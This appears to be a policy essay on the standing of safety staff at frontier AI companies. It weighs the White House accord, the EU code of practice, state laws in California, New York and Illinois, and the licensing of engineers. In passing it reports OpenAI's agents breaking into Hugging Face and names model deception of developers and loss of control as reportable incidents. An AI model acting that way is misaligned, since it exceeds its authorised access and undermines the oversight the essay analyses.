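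Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about Anthropic's motives. One wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if such a public promise were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably reveal it.

A third, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, arguing that stopping would be a bad bet if the company's leaders think things have an 80% chance of going well when they develop AI quickly and 60% when a rival does. This argument holds only if Anthropic's participation doesn't make the race faster and more dangerous. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argued that a leading company can lead the others to adopt safer practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On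 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the best of those practices inadequate, but grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown.

A month before the announcement, Mowshowitz took the filing to show that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The delay shows that founders with secure control can do more than their filing suggests. It reveals less about the standing of the safety staff, because Amodei wrote only that "we" had decided. The staff may have demanded the delay, or learned that the chief executive already agreed with them.

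### After the public listing

Public shareholders could not have blocked the delay because, according to the filing, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. They may not have wanted to block it, since the shares rose about 7% after the announcement, but one morning's trading is weak evidence. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or may have been reacting to that weekend's rumours that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. Shareholders' reaction to a delay that let a competitor take customers would be better evidence.

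The share price could still affect decisions through employees, who can now see every day what their stock is worth. If a long delay halved the price, many of them might turn against whoever had asked for the delay. Even a founder with 50.1% of the vote would find it hard to ignore them, because they can leave.

The listing may also help safety staff. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, so its lawyers have a reason to check what it says about risk. At other technology companies, ethics staff found that a legal requirement was the most reliable way to get a product changed. But fear of lawsuits can lead a company to publish less. Mowshowitz thought the company had already played down, in its filing, both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

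The founders' share of control lapses once too few of them remain, while the trust will go on choosing most of the directors. Who the trustees are would then matter much more. In October, four of the five trustee seats were filled, by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought they looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

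## Laws and agreements that require safety roles

Anthropic loosened its safety framework in February 2026, and OpenAI put its safety staff under a research executive in July. Each company made the change on its own authority. Outside rules could make it harder to reduce the standing of safety staff. Since 2025, governments have tried a European code, three American state laws and a voluntary accord with the White House.

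| Instrument | Role it creates | Powers of the role | Whom the role answers to | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, signed September 2026 | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Check that safety controls work and see that problems get fixed | The board committee | No legal penalty |
| European code, July 2025 | Four roles, from board oversight to internal audit | Left to the company, which must provide adequate staff, money, information and computing power | The board or an equivalent independent body | Fines under the EU's AI Act |
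| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No new post, but protection for employees who handle severe risks | Report a danger without retaliation | Their usual managers | Up to $1 million per violation; employees can sue over retaliation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | None | Not applicable | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Outside auditor, and protected employees as in California | The auditor sees unredacted material and reports on compliance | The company hires the auditor, and the state gets a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

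### The White House accord

President Trump signed the accord on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives all the reports.

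The internal team resembles what other industries call internal audit. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines internal audit as a team that continually assesses risk management, reports directly to the board and is independent of senior management. The accord provides for reports to the board but not for independence, so a company could put the team under its head of product, who would then set the team's budget and pay.

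The companies have since agreed on deadlines, but the commitments have become weaker. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the September text required each company to "empower" an internal team to make sure the controls work. Under the new commitments listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, announce a roadmap for technical controls and hire an external auditor by 31 December, though no date has been set for the auditors to finish. By 31 January 2027 each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee.

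The change of verb may only be a press officer's shorthand. But OpenAI already has a safety organisation and a board committee, so it could meet most of these deadlines without giving anyone more power. The auditors will also start before the standards exist, and will then check each company against standards it wrote itself.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. A signed public promise still has some value, because safety staff can cite it in meetings and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about keeping it. It is most useful against a company that forms no team at all, since a company that forms one and always overrules it would still have kept the promise.

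### The European code

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Following the code is one way to show that they have done so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to satisfy the Act by other means.

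The code is much more specific than the accord about who should do what. It asks each company to assign four responsibilities:

- A committee of the board, or a similar independent body, oversees how the company handles systemic risk.
- Executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or product development.
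- Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the whole system works.

A company that organises itself this way is presumed to have met that part of the code, but a company with a different arrangement has to be ready to justify it.

The rule about the monitoring executive is directly relevant to OpenAI's merger of its safety and research organisations. Mia Glaese is responsible for both, so OpenAI could not give her the monitoring role and keep the presumption. It could name someone else, but an executive with the right title and no staff would add little. The rule also treats both research and product development as activities that create risk, so replacing product managers with researchers would not make the monitoring more independent.

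Signatories also promise their safety staff "appropriate" resources, meaning people, money, information and computing power, but the code gives no amounts. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, which someone could at least check. A company's claim that its resources are appropriate is harder to dispute, particularly for a regulator that doesn't know how long a good evaluation takes.

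In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. European law therefore lets a regulator outside the company stop a release, but that regulator will usually learn of a problem later than the company's own staff.

### Frameworks and whistleblowers in the state laws

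The frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois share a template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Their main duties fall on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models before releasing them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Each law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

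None of the three laws specifies who inside the company should decide whether a model is safe. Each company describes its own governance in its framework and then has to follow that framework, which gives its internal promises some legal force. If a framework requires a named officer to approve each launch, launching without that approval could lead to a fine.

However, a company can avoid a safety commitment by changing it. In Illinois, it must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped its general commitment to pause, so it could have dropped that commitment under this law too. The laws also give lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, since a company can't be fined for skipping a step it never promised.

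New York came closest to restricting the launch decision itself. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

The whistleblower rules may do more for safety staff than the frameworks do. California's *SB 53* protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This defines safety staff by their tasks, whatever their training. They may report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but it doesn't have to break any rule. By contrast, Boeing engineers' concerns about the 737 MAX's software went unaddressed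 because it broke no requirement.

If the company retaliates, covered employees can sue and recover their lawyers' fees, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. The burden of proof shifts to the company only if an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Illinois protects the same group. Its large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter. California requires a similar channel. Directors may learn from these summaries about problems that executives would have left out of their own briefings. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

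California's protection has gaps that matter for a company with many product engineers. A product engineer who finds a dangerous fault is probably not a covered employee, although general labour law protects anyone who reports lawbreaking. The law also wouldn't have covered the expert testers who disliked OpenAI's GPT-4o update, because flattery was not a catastrophic risk under its definition. It protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to act, which excludes reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 might therefore find it hard to rely on this law for what they told METR, whatever the merits of their case.

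### Audits in Illinois

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, after the state's House passed it 110 to 0. From 1 January 2028, the law will require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other American law does. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that the process works.

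Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer may restrict note-taking and make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment, so readers of an Illinois report may also see the auditor's conclusions without much of the reasoning behind them.

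The report must assess how the company has designated and "empowered" the senior people who implement the rules. Latham & Watkins expects auditors to ask whether these people have the authority and resources to do their jobs. This requirement comes closer than anything else in the five instruments to measuring the standing of safety staff. The law allows an auditor to list what safety staff asked for at each launch in the past year and record how often they got it, or simply to check that the organisation chart includes a chief safety officer.

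The rest of the audit covers whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which mostly means following its own framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company's leadership to reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. An auditor could therefore find OpenAI fully compliant even if its leadership had rejected every recommendation that year.

Few people are qualified to audit AI safety. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. There are perhaps half a dozen large clients, so an audit firm could not easily afford to lose one. Boeing employed the engineers who approved its designs on the government's behalf. The Illinois rules avoid the worst of that arrangement because the auditor is not an employee, but the company still chooses its auditor.

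The fines are also small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue was about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so it would take in the $1 million maximum for a first violation in 16 minutes and the $3 million maximum for a later one in 48 minutes. At that rate, the European maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be nearly $1 billion. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might cost it more in lost customers than any state fine.

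Congress could replace all three laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act of 2026. The draft would create independent verification organisations and protect whistleblowers, but it would restrict state regulation for three years. Illinois will accept a federal standard in place of its own only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as those in the state law, but this condition would have no effect if Congress overrode the state law altogether.

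### Licensing AI engineers

The laws so far regulate companies. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes regulating individuals instead. Sharma argues that AI causes harm largely because its engineers don't know how to build safer systems or are told not to. Under the proposal, anyone building commercial AI products would need a licence. Licensed engineers would develop technical standards for different fields and discipline colleagues who broke them, as doctors do.

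If a manager tells an engineer to skip a safety test so that a launch can go ahead, the engineer can currently refuse, but may lose the job, and the manager can ask another engineer. If skipping the test breached a professional standard, any engineer who agreed to skip it would risk losing their licence and perhaps being sued for malpractice, and the manager could not legally give the work to someone without a licence. Refusing would be safer for the engineer and more likely to stop the launch. Robert Lund changed his mind about the Challenger launch after his boss told him to put on his "management hat". If he could have lost his licence for breaching a professional duty, he would at least have had a reason to keep judging the launch as an engineer.

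Licensing would also make the mix of staff matter less. Product engineers, researchers and safety staff would all have the same minimum duty, so a company could not weaken it by hiring more of one group.

Licensing, though, depends on a standard that tells engineers when to refuse, and critics doubt that the field knows enough to write one. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers as premature. The American council that sets engineering exams introduced one in software in 2013 and dropped it six years later, after only 81 people had taken it. Few took it mainly because hardly any software job required a licence, but that also leaves little experience to build on. AI changes faster than most software. Anthropic could not settle whether its models posed a biological risk even after supporting a long laboratory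 trial, so it is unclear what answer an examiner could have marked as correct.

Defenders of licensing can reply that professions often develop their knowledge after they organise, and that an exam could cover subjects that change slowly, such as statistics, security and how to test a claim. Such an exam would be worth having, but the standard would be least developed for engineers facing new dangers, who most need a licence.

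The other main objection is that established companies could shape the licence to protect themselves. In North Carolina, a state board made up mostly of practising dentists ordered people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from competition law. The largest AI companies employ many of the people who could write the licensing exam. These companies could require experience that only a large company can offer, or make their existing practices the standard courts use to judge negligence. A new company with stricter practices might then struggle to hire.

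Employers might also seek an exemption. Most American states already exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from needing a licence, which is why many people who design aircraft and rockets don't have one. AI agents also now do so much of the work that it is no longer obvious who the engineer is. The person who approves the agents' work might have to hold the licence, and could be signing for far more code than anyone can read.

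### Which duties would change a decision

*Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019), by the safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan, makes a distinction that is useful for sorting these requirements. Safety work is what an organisation does in the name of safety, while the safety of work is how well the organisation actually protects people from harm. Fitting a guard to a dangerous machine is safety work that improves the safety of work. Filling in a form about the machine is also safety work, but it may leave the machine just as dangerous.

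Rae and Provan don't think organisations do the paperwork cynically. It reassures staff that the company cares, shows outsiders that someone is in charge, and keeps procedures running. Because these are real needs, an activity that meets them can last for years without anyone checking whether it prevents accidents. NASA did safety work on the O-rings, including meetings, waivers and signatures, but did not change the joint.

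One way to apply the distinction to an AI company is to ask what each duty would change when an executive wants to launch a model that safety staff distrust. Some of the new duties would change nothing. A transparency report listing a model's languages and intended uses describes a decision the company has already made. An annual ownership statement would not affect the launch, and a board committee that meets once to review compliance would probably never hear about it.

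The European requirement for a monitoring executive with no research or product duties is more promising, because it adds someone to the discussion who has no launch of their own to protect. Whistleblower rights could also matter before anyone uses them, because an executive who knows that a tester can go to the attorney general has a reason to take the tester's objection seriously, or at least to write down a better answer.

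Incident reporting works more slowly. It could change later launches if the state sees a pattern that a single company has missed. But the definitions of a reportable incident are narrow. In Illinois, reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so under rules like these a lawyer might argue that the company had nothing to report.

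Published frameworks may or may not help safety staff, depending on how specific they are. A written threshold helped OpenAI's staff in August 2026, when the finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level had definite consequences under the company's own rules. A framework that required only "appropriate" review would have given them no specific rule to cite. The Illinois audits could likewise become a yearly exercise in collecting signatures, or they could reveal that a company had ignored its testers.

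Even useless paperwork takes time, often from people who would otherwise be testing models. The larger danger is probably that executives and regulators see a thick file and stop asking questions.

### What no instrument requires

None of these laws and agreements gives any employee the authority to stop a launch or a training run. None sets a minimum number of safety staff, a share of computing power for safety work, or a number of days that testers must have with the final version of a model. They also do not require a company that dismisses its head of safety to announce it and discuss the reasons with a regulator, as bank supervisors ask when a bank removes its chief risk officer.

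Laws can require safety roles, as they do in nuclear power. American regulations require at least two senior operators and two other operators, each with a personal licence, on every shift at a plant running a single reactor. An operator who thinks the reactor is unsafe can shut it down without asking the company. David Robinson had this kind of industry in mind when he called for slower and more careful releases at OpenAI.

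An AI company could easily evade a minimum staffing rule, because it could meet almost any quota by relabelling its content moderators as safety staff. Regulators can set a number for a control room because they know what its operators have to do, but nobody knows how many people it takes to judge a new model. A minimum testing period would be harder to fake and would give safety staff time, which product teams often deny them. However, a fixed period might be too long for a small update and too short for a model like Astra.

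Legislators might reasonably hesitate to give one employee the authority to block launches of a product with hundreds of millions of users. That employee doesn't bear the consequences of a mistaken delay, and testers who catch most bad updates may also object to many good ones.

A weaker rule would avoid most of that. The law could require a named safety officer to sign each launch decision and let the chief executive overrule the officer only in writing, with copies to the board and the regulator. No such rule required NASA's managers to tell the launch director about the Thiokol engineers' objections before the Challenger launch.
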